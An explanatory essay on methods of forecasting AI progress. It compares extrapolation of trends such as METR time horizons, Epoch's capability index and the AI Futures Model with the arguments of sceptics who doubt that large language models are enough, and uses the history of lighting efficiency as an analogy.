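# Forecasting AI progress: extending current designs or allowing for different ones

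## What an AI forecast measures and what it holds fixed

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and by when. Governments use these estimates to plan regulation, companies to plan spending, and researchers to decide which safety problems are urgent. Most forecasters start from the record of existing systems, especially large language models (LLMs), which are trained to predict text and then usually trained further to answer questions, reason and act. Critics reply that this record covers only one kind of system, and that engineers repair and replace the systems they build. How strong this objection is depends on what is being forecast, and a single sentence about the future of AI can be read as several different forecasts.

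### One forecast at three levels

Take an example from early 2026. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, wrote that AI agents could be carrying out week-long pieces of software work by the late 2020s. If a recent acceleration lasted, the date would be late 2026 or early 2027. (An agent is an AI that takes many steps on its own towards a goal. The dates come from a trend in time horizons, the length of task that an AI completes with a stated success rate.)

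This forecast rests partly on an expectation about components such as chips. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), puts the growth in computation per dollar from better hardware at about 1.5 times a year over six decades. The hardware forecast would hold whatever programs people chose to run.

Readers might take the RAND forecast as a claim that the transformer, the design behind today's leading models, will become good enough to do a week of programming. They could also take it as a claim only that some machine, whatever its design, will produce working software that now takes a person a week. If transformers stall in 2027 and a different design does the work in 2028, the forecast would be roughly right only under the second reading.

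Published estimates often mix the levels. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly growth rates of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for spending on it and 3 for algorithms. They round the product, 11.25, down to 10 and call it the growth of effective compute. The hardware rate describes a part, while the algorithm rate is closer to describing the job. Researchers measure the algorithm rate as the fall in computation needed to reach a fixed score, so a change of design counts towards it like any other improvement.

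### The price of light

The levels are easier to separate in lighting than in AI because the record is long and people have kept paying for the same thing, illumination, even as lamps changed a great deal. The economist William Nordhaus chose lighting for that reason in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality*, a study of prices going back to Babylonian times.

The filament bulb is one design within that history. Human Progress' *lighting costs near nothing now*, which draws on Nordhaus, gives 2.6 lumens of visible light per watt of power for a bulb of 1883. According to the US Department of Energy's *The History of the Light Bulb* (2013), European inventors improved the bulb with a tungsten filament in 1904, and Irving Langmuir discovered in 1913 that an inert gas inside the bulb doubled its efficiency.

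Later gains were smaller. By 1990 the filament bulb gave about 14.2 lumens per watt, between five and six times the 1883 figure. Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom* reports a fivefold gain in electric lamps from 1879 to 1913. The starting points differ slightly, but most of the improvement seems to have come before the First World War. In the 1950s researchers could still turn only about a tenth of the bulb's energy into light, and they moved on to other kinds of lamp.

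A chart of the efficiency of filament bulbs drawn in 1950 would have looked nearly flat and been a poor guide to the price of light. Fluorescent tubes were about three times as efficient, and by 1951 they produced more of the light in the United States than filament bulbs did. In 2013 the Department of Energy gave 73 lumens per watt for a compact fluorescent bulb and an average of 85 for light-emitting diode (LED) bulbs. Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson found in *Seven centuries of energy services* (2006) that lighting in the United Kingdom cost less than one three-thousandth as much in 2000 as in 1800.

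Measuring only one part of a system can also mislead a forecaster. According to Visualizing Energy, electricity at first cost five times as much as gas, but electric lighting was ten times as efficient, so the light cost about half as much. A forecaster who tracked only energy prices would have wrongly concluded that electric light was more expensive than gaslight.

### How today's systems work

In AI, the counterpart of the filament bulb is the transformer, a kind of neural network. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another through connections, each with a strength called a weight. During training, the network produces an output, and an algorithm works out how wrong it was and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the network learns patterns this way, without anyone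 writing them in by hand. "Deep learning" means training a network that has many layers.

Earlier language networks, called recurrent networks, processed a sentence one word at a time. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) recounts how, in 2017, a team at Google that wanted to process the words in parallel developed the transformer. It gives each word a list of numbers, then uses a mechanism called attention to adjust each list based on the others, so "bank" ends up with different numbers next to "river" than next to "loan". Because the transformer processes words in parallel, developers can spread the work over very large numbers of chips.

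Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. The model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model tries something, receives a reward if the result is good, and becomes more likely to do the same again. The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. Genewein and colleagues report that these later stages have begun to use as much computation as pretraining, or more.

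A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes it as the AI reasoning to itself. A longer chain uses more computation on a question, so letting a model write more can improve its answers without making the model larger.

A scaling law, finally, is a formula that researchers fit to many training runs in order to predict how good a larger run will be. A common form is

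L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's average error in predicting text (its "loss"), N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants estimated from experiments. The computation required is roughly proportional to N times D. If α were 0.3, each tenfold increase in the number of weights would halve the term A/N^α. Progress is regular, but each step takes far more computation than the one before, and increasing N and D cannot reduce the loss below E.

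According to *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), confidence in these laws explains much of the past five years' investment in AI, although there is little theory of where they come from. The laws' constants describe one family of models on one kind of data, so a different design may follow a different curve. L measures how well a model predicts text, and Sarma and colleagues call the relationship between such measures and general intelligence unclear.

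### From the 1950s to reasoning models

The dates below mostly come from Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a blog post that lists the landmark discoveries behind modern LLMs. Because the list covers only work that led to those models, it leaves out approaches that were abandoned. The table adds the largest of these, the expert systems of the 1980s.

| Date | Development | What was new |
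|---|---|---|
| 1950s | Neural networks | Learning by adjusting connections |
| 1967 | Multilayer perceptron | Extra layers between input and output |
| 1980s | Expert systems | Large collections of hand-written rules |
| About 2010 | Modern deep learning | Many-layered networks and large datasets |
| 2017 | Transformer | Attention, with all words handled in parallel |
| 2022 | Chatbots | Reinforcement learning from human ratings |
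| 2024 | Reasoning models | Long chains of thought before the answer |

In the last two rows, developers kept the transformer but changed how they trained it and how much computation it used when answering. If a paradigm is a design together with the way people train and use it, there have been three since 2017, all based on the transformer. The claim that "the current paradigm is running out" can therefore be modest or very large, and people who make it do not always say which they mean.

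As of December 2026, the strongest systems carry out long projects in software and mathematics. Genewein and colleagues' list of the year's results includes a proof that the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing, and the conversion of Bun, a 500,000-line codebase, to another programming language in under two weeks. The conversion would take a programmer much more than a week, but a single success does not establish a success rate.

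### Fixes, alternative designs and real stops

When a trend seems to be nearing a limit, a forecaster has to allow for three outcomes. The first is a fix, which removes the limit and keeps most of the design. The tungsten filament and the long chains of thought of 2024 were both fixes. The second is an alternative design, which does the same job with a different structure or training method. The fluorescent tube was an alternative to the incandescent bulb, and the transformer was an alternative to the recurrent network. The third is a real stop, in which neither a fix nor a new design gets past the limit during the forecast period.

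Fixes to current AI designs are easier to foresee than new designs. Genewein and colleagues distinguish "evolutions" of the current paradigm, which large research communities are already working on, from shifts to wholly new architectures or training procedures, which they consider nearly impossible to predict. They count better memory and the ability to keep learning after training as evolutions. The line between the two categories is blurry, however. They discuss Mamba, which processes long sequences without the transformer's attention, under evolutions, but it could just as well count as an alternative design.

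Physics limits how efficient lamps can become. A lamp that turned all its power into light would give 683 lumens per watt, but only if that light were the green to which the eye is most sensitive. The ceiling for white light is lower. The Department of Energy's *2019 Lighting R&D* (2020) puts the practical maximum for the newest design, LEDs that make white light with a phosphor coating, at 255 lumens per watt. Even at that limit, the price of light could keep falling if lamps or electricity became cheaper.

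AI also has hard limits from physics, logic and the theory of computation, but Genewein and colleagues think these may be far above the level of practical systems. Progress could stop much sooner for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of money, electricity, chips or training data. A forecast about 2030 would be nearly the same whether such a shortage lasted five years or fifty.

### Two opposite errors

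Forecasters make a mistake when they treat one design's limit as the field's limit. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) cites Frey and Osborne's influential 2013 paper, which estimated which jobs computers could take over. Frey and Osborne wrote that what computers can do ultimately depends on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency. This was a fair description of most software at the time, but deep learning then produced systems that do many tasks without anyone writing down the rules or even understanding the model's internal computations.

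The same step appears in the argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, is far away because LLMs can never become AGI. As Astral Codex Ten points out, the conclusion does not follow even if the premise is true. It needs a further premise about how long it would take to develop a replacement for LLMs. *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on what simple neural networks could not compute, prompted a similar dispute.

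The opposite mistake is to assume that some fix will always be found. The efficiency of lighting seems to have improved steadily only if the record starts late enough. In the Human Progress figures, a sesame-oil lamp of the kind the Babylonians used gives about 0.06 lumens per watt and an eighteenth-century spermaceti candle about 0.10, less than a doubling in over three thousand years. Fouquet and Pearson, who documented the later collapse in the price of light, warn against relying too heavily on past trends in long-run forecasts of energy use.

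AI has also had a long wait for better methods. Cyc, the most ambitious expert-systems project, received roughly 500 million dollars over a decade, according to Sarma and colleagues, but hand-written rules still did not lead to general intelligence. The methods that went furthest came decades later, from a different line of research. If LLMs stop improving, Astral Codex Ten expects only a few months of confusion while the leading laboratories try proposals they already have. That may be right, but it assumes that one of the proposals works.

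Forecasters have four main ways of dealing with this uncertainty. Some fit a curve to past measurements and extend it. Others ask what LLMs lack and how long it would take to supply it. A third group estimates the computation, data and feedback that any system would need to do a particular task, often using the human brain as the yardstick. A fourth group writes scenarios that describe concretely how events could unfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, includes four scenarios to 2030, developed by the OECD, that range from stagnation to accelerating progress.

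## The case for extending current trends

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, calls extrapolating from past trends the best way to forecast AI progress, and thinks it may work even if LLMs never become AGI. Extrapolation does not require a theory of the next system. A rate of improvement that has lasted for years already reflects many setbacks and fixes, so extrapolators ask anyone who expects the trend to break to explain why it would break now.

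### From a measurement to a date

The forecaster first chooses a measure that keeps its meaning as models change, then transforms the data so that the trend is close to a straight line. Taking the logarithm does this for a quantity that grows by a steady factor, such as the length of task an AI can complete. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so forecasters often use its log-odds instead, which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the success rate.

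OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the success rate of the company's coding agents on research tasks needing two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Adding 23 points every seven months would give an impossible 115% by July 2028. Multiplying the odds of success instead avoids this problem. The odds rose from about 0.30 to 0.85, a factor of nearly 2.9, and multiplying them by that factor every seven months gives success rates of about 71%, 87% and then 95% in July 2028.

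The forecaster then fits a line to the transformed data and extends it. For a time horizon that doubles every d months, the extended line is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is today's horizon and t is the number of months ahead. Over 24 months, a doubling time of seven months gives 2^(24/7), about an 11-fold rise. A doubling time of four months gives 2^6, or 64-fold. If H₀ is 12 hours, the slower rate leads to tasks of about 130 hours, a little over three weeks of full-time work. The faster rate leads to 768 hours, more than four months of it.

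Finally, the forecaster states how far off the dates could be. A mistake about today's level, H₀, shifts every date by the same amount. With four-month doublings, for example, overstating H₀ by a factor of two makes each date four months too early. A mistake about the doubling time shifts later dates more than earlier ones.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure of this kind. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a logistic curve relating the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

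p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a task takes a human, and k sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals H. If k were 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of H.

The horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent works on it, and agents usually take much less time than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates can vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

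METR originally estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but since 2024 the doubling time has been closer to four months. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a definite date. It rejects an S-shaped curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and because tiny changes in the data can produce very different ceilings when only the early part of the S is fitted. This sensitivity is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but it also means that we could not detect one a few doublings ahead from the data.

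At the start of 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, extended the trend and guessed 24 hours for the end of the year. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, was then measured at about 12 hours. By March, Cotra had called her guess much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

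The 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is over three and a half doublings above the bottom, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace. In May, METR added an early measurement of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not give reliable figures above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added far longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

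### Epoch's Capabilities Index

A single set of tasks eventually becomes too easy. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, deals with this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and assumes that

log-odds of the model's score = a × (C − D)

A fitting procedure looks for the values that best reproduce all the known benchmark scores together. Because many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, the index can compare an old model with a new one even if the two have no benchmark in common. As models approach the maximum score on older benchmarks, harder ones can replace them. The zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so only differences between index scores are meaningful.

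In August 2026 the forecasters at the AI Futures Project put the frontier at 161 on Epoch's index. Epoch estimates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, the gain has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

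Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's recent rate. The agreement is reassuring about the arithmetic, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the conversion comes from models in METR's own sample and both measures depend mostly on tasks that a computer can score.

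The newest figures suggest that progress has sped up at one company. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main finding that Anthropic's version of the ECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Growth rose from about 15 points a year to about 29, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. When METR tried other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the ratio ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

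METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI doing research work, and is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of METR's account. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of the speed-up to rising spending and other inputs.

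### How the AI Futures Model produces dates

Before a government can use a score of 161 to predict when AI will take over a job, someone has to decide what score the job requires. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, does this with a simulation called the AI Futures Model.

One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The original version assumed a time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, then estimated how much effective compute it would take to reach that horizon. The simulation increases effective compute year by year. As AI improves, it does more of the research, which speeds up later improvement.

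AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo cut the assumed doubling time of the horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That last change was a judgement about how capable an Automated Coder must be, which cannot be derived from a trend.

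By August the AI Futures Project had become uneasy about this step, because it was unclear whether any particular horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder. It added methods that extend trends in company revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simplest uplift calculation assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central guesses were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. If today's uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the same calculation would give spring 2030.

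Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress at the company by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%.

The table shows the authors' central estimates. The last two rows use a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

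| Forecast published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The November dates assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

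The change is based on several calculations. Extending the recent improvement in "research taste", the ability to pick promising experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of uplift gives mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues also kept only the simulation runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027. These results are not independent, because several rely on the same report or on other figures from Anthropic. The researchers also investigated why their model had missed the acceleration but reached no strong conclusion.

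Others accept the evidence but draw a milder conclusion. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns that small changes in an accelerating trend can greatly shift the forecast dates.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why researchers' labour has to speed up by much more than double to double the overall pace of AI progress. Progress comes from more computation as well as better algorithms, so doubling its pace might require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Better algorithms in turn depend on experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because the easiest ideas are found first. Staff at Anthropic report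 a speedup of about twelve times. A straight line drawn through the past year would underestimate future progress if AI keeps raising this speedup quickly, and overestimate it if the speedup levels off while ideas get harder to find.

### If LLMs stop improving

All these calculations could fail if LLMs reached a limit. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that a leading laboratory has little reason to risk its money on another paradigm while larger LLMs keep giving better results, but that every laboratory will have a strong reason to try alternatives once the improvement stops. He argues that new paradigms have allowed scaling to continue in the past, after an old one stopped turning extra computation into progress efficiently. The next paradigm would therefore most likely start where LLMs leave off and progress at the same rate, so a forecast based on LLM trends could be nearly right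 about the date even if AI came to use a different design.

The argument requires candidate paradigms to be available already. That is plausible given the size of the field, but Alexander's account of the laboratories' incentives suggests that the candidates will be immature. If laboratories avoid risky alternatives while LLMs are succeeding, nobody will have tested the alternatives at full scale when they are needed. Alexander also expects a few months of confusion, which does not fit easily with his separate estimate that a discovery as large as the transformer could take years.

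The new paradigm also has to start near the old one's level. Suppose it begins with a time horizon one-eighth as long as the best LLM's and improves at the old rate, doubling every four months. It needs three doublings, or a year, to reach that LLM's level, on top of the time spent finding the paradigm. If its time horizon begins one-thousandth as long, reaching that level takes more than three years.

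Alexander expects a high starting point because the computers already exist. He says most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went on scaling up, which a laboratory would not have to repeat. This is a strong argument about hardware, but it is less clear how much else would carry over, since years of work on training methods and data have gone into getting the most out of transformers.

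### Saturated tests and messy work

Forecasters who extrapolate trends often acknowledge the weaknesses of their measures. After METR (2026) enlarged its task set to 228 in January, only 31 of the tasks took people eight hours or more. It had timed people on just five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. It also found that the trend depended somewhat on which tasks it included.

The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and a definite test of success, and the people METR times are closer to new hires than to staff who know the project. METR reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. In one of November's new tests, models designed evaluations for METR's researchers to use. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of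 them useful.

Records of actual work support the same conclusion. OpenAI found that its agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of jobs that involved writing code for running and serving models. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for faulty instructions and tools. A horizon inferred from the ECI would be 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

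A gap of that size would not invalidate an extrapolation if it stayed constant. Real work that always lagged the benchmark by a factor of 33 would be about five doublings behind, or 20 months at the recent pace. Naam's more serious objection is that the gap is widening, because the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. If that continued, adding a fixed delay would not correct the forecast. However, OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed the mix of tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. If the tasks became harder, progress would look slower than it was, but four months of records from one company are too few to show how much of the difference this explains.

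## The case that large language models are not enough

Many researchers think LLMs will never match human intelligence, however large they become. In a survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of 475 respondents, most of them academics, thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Someone could have answered "unlikely" while expecting LLMs to succeed once they had better memory, or a different design to succeed within two years or within fifty, so the result is not a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

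People who doubt that LLMs are enough draw opposite conclusions. Some expect progress to stall, leaving LLMs as useful tools and not much more. Others expect a sudden jump, in which someone finds a far better design that passes human ability before most people have heard of it.

### LeCun and world models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, is the best-known advocate of replacing LLMs. He left Meta after 12 years as its chief AI scientist and raised a reported one billion dollars for a new company, AMI Labs (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). LeCun considers LLMs useful, but he said in a September lecture that they were not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026).

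Part of LeCun's case rests on the difference between text and sensor data. Text is made from a limited set of words and word fragments, so an LLM can give every possible next fragment a probability. Video of a street has no such list of possible next images, because images vary continuously, and nobody could predict many of the details, such as how each leaf will move. AMI Labs argues that generative models, which try to produce the next piece of data in full, work badly on this kind of data. The company is developing world models, which reduce what a sensor records to an abstract description, leave out the unpredictable details, and predict how the description will change. If the model also takes actions into account, a robot can compare the likely results of several plans before it moves. LeCun's design for this is called the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA).

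LeCun also wants machines that have lasting memory and keep learning. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that today's models learn "essentially nothing" once companies deploy them. When conditions change, engineers have to collect new data and build a new model. A bigger training set would not solve the problem, because real life keeps producing cases that no training set contains. They propose a system that learns by watching and by acting, with a controller that switches between the two. The weakness is real, but fixing it may not require replacing LLMs. Genewein and colleagues count the ability to keep learning among the likely improvements to the current paradigm.

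Another argument concerns the speed of learning. LeCun (2024) told audiences that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours and that any house cat can plan complex actions. He explains the difference between people and LLMs by comparing how much data each takes in, and the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức gives his figures in *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh*. An LLM might train on 20 trillion fragments of text at about three bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about two megabytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 100 terabytes in total.

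The comparison shows that text is not the only large source of data, but it does not show that children learn from few examples, because by LeCun's count the child has taken in more data than the LLM. Most of the child's data is repetitive, since one moment looks much like the next, so bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. The better argument is that years of watching the world give the teenager a general understanding that makes driving quick to learn, and that reading does not provide it.

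When an LLM helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that we still have no level-5 self-driving car, which could drive anywhere a person can, and no robot that comes close to an eight-year-old, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). Some readers objected that a teenager learning to drive has had 17 years of training, and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers.

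LeCun is right about level 5 self-driving, but much work, including most AI research, involves no driving or handling of objects. An LLM could take over that work while robots remained clumsy, and this would matter greatly to governments even if LeCun were proved right about physical skills.

LeCun's position is also hard to test because it has no date. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, rejects AGI as a goal on the grounds that human intelligence is itself specialised. It proposes judging an AI by how quickly it learns new tasks, which is at least measurable, but it does not predict what LLMs will score. LeCun's economic forecast is more definite. In June he warned of a "big bubble explosion" unless AI laboratories raise their prices (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns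 of AI bubble*). This too is conditional, and a financial crash would not settle what LLMs can do.

### Predictions of a stall

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another sceptic, has made predictions that are easier to check. He has long argued that LLMs are unreliable and that making them bigger will not produce AGI. He prefers neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with older methods based on explicit rules and symbols. In his forecasts for 2026, he predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and reported that 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 were correct by his own scoring. In an earlier *Review of past predictions*, he judged his warnings about technical limits largely accurate but admitted being "flat out wrong about investors", who kept giving OpenAI money.

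Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk on the forum LessWrong, made a more detailed argument in *A Bear Case* (March 2025). Ruthenis describes an LLM's abilities as scattered points in the space of possible problems. The model can solve problems whose solutions appear in its training data, and problems very close to those, but it may fail at a task that seems almost identical to one it does well. Ruthenis argues that long projects go wrong because they gradually move away from anything the model has memorised, and that reinforcement learning adds more points only where a computer can easily check the answer.

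Ruthenis expected benchmark scores to keep rising. He thought models would probably beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2025, and that later models up to GPT-6 would bring small conveniences and "meaningless benchmark jumps". This part of the forecast is nearly impossible to score because he dismissed the most obvious evidence against it in advance.

Lunt (2025), in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, argues that the structure of LLMs limits how they can think. Information passes through an LLM's layers in one direction, so the model can carry out only a limited number of steps before it must choose the next fragment of text. Lunt thinks this is enough for "shallow" thinking, such as recall and step-by-step calculation, but not for the "deep" thinking that finds new connections and leads to scientific breakthroughs. In Lunt's view, a chain of thought helps only a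 little because the model must compress its unfinished ideas into words. Lunt presents these claims as intuition from working with LLMs on code, and adds a list of predictions with a deadline.

| Prediction | Made by | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Marcus | Holding, with a year left |
| Long chains of thought will not lead to mathematics being "solved" | Ruthenis | In serious doubt |
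| Reinforcement learning will not carry over to work that is hard to check | Ruthenis | Partly holding |
| Software agents will keep breaking down in complex codebases | Ruthenis | Wrong in at least one large case |
| No important scientific breakthroughs by the end of 2027, except by accident | Lunt | Wrong, if mathematics counts |
| By the end of 2027, people broadly agree that LLMs are levelling off | Lunt | No sign of it yet |

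The conversion of the Bun codebase is hard to reconcile with the claim that agents fail once a codebase gets complicated. OpenAI's records from its own staff support the sceptics more, since the company's agents still failed at the majority of jobs in some categories.

### What the Riemann proof changes

Mathematics matters most to this forecast because Ruthenis made an exception for it. He wrote that if mathematics were solved, he could not estimate the consequences, and his other predictions might no longer hold. He did not define "solved", and proving one theorem does not meet any strict definition, but the Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, as saying that a week earlier forecasters had still expected the proof in 2035.

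Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's LLM, Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls it "genuinely amazing" but points out that Alpöge guided the work for months, which would have been unnecessary if Claude were an AGI. That is a fair defence of his own prediction but a much weaker defence of Lunt's, because a model limited to recall and routine calculation should not have been able to contribute much, even with an excellent guide.

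Marcus also describes the proof as inelegant and 250,000 pages long, but Alpöge later said the number was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the true length as about 60,000 pages and reports that Alpöge suspects most of it is unnecessary. Mathematicians have so far struggled to learn anything from the proof. This supports Ruthenis's separate doubt that AI would change how people think about mathematics, since no computer can check whether an idea is illuminating.

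The proof's correctness, however, is extremely easy to check. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a small program tests every logical step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Lean's developers had confirmed it by the next day. This success fits the view that reinforcement learning works where checking is easy. Ruthenis seems to have been wrong about how far a model could get in such areas, so the dispute is now about how much valuable work lies outside them.

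In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, published in February, Yang (2026) lists three areas where trying something out is slow or expensive, and where the gains from games, mathematics and coding had not carried over: robotics, scientific experiments and machine-learning engineering. The inclusion of machine-learning engineering already looks dated. By the autumn, METR attributed most of the recent acceleration in progress at Anthropic to AI doing research work. Yudkowsky, in the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the proof to extend to anything people can definitely test, including better ways of making AI. If he is right, LLMs could remain poor at work that can't be tested and still help to design whatever replaces them.

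### Byrnes and the sudden jump

Even if LLM progress stalls, Ruthenis expects someone to find a different approach, probably in the 2030s, after which "by default, everyone will die" within a year. LeCun strongly favors a different approach, but told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried at all about AI wiping out humanity. Doubts about LLMs therefore do not settle whether AI is dangerous, or even whether any danger is distant.

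Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how AI might work like a brain, makes the fullest argument for a jump. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) predicts that LLMs will never do things like start a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. People can do such things, so some algorithm must be able to. He thinks that algorithm has a fairly simple core which LLMs lack, and that developers are making up for this with enormous amounts of computation and engineering.

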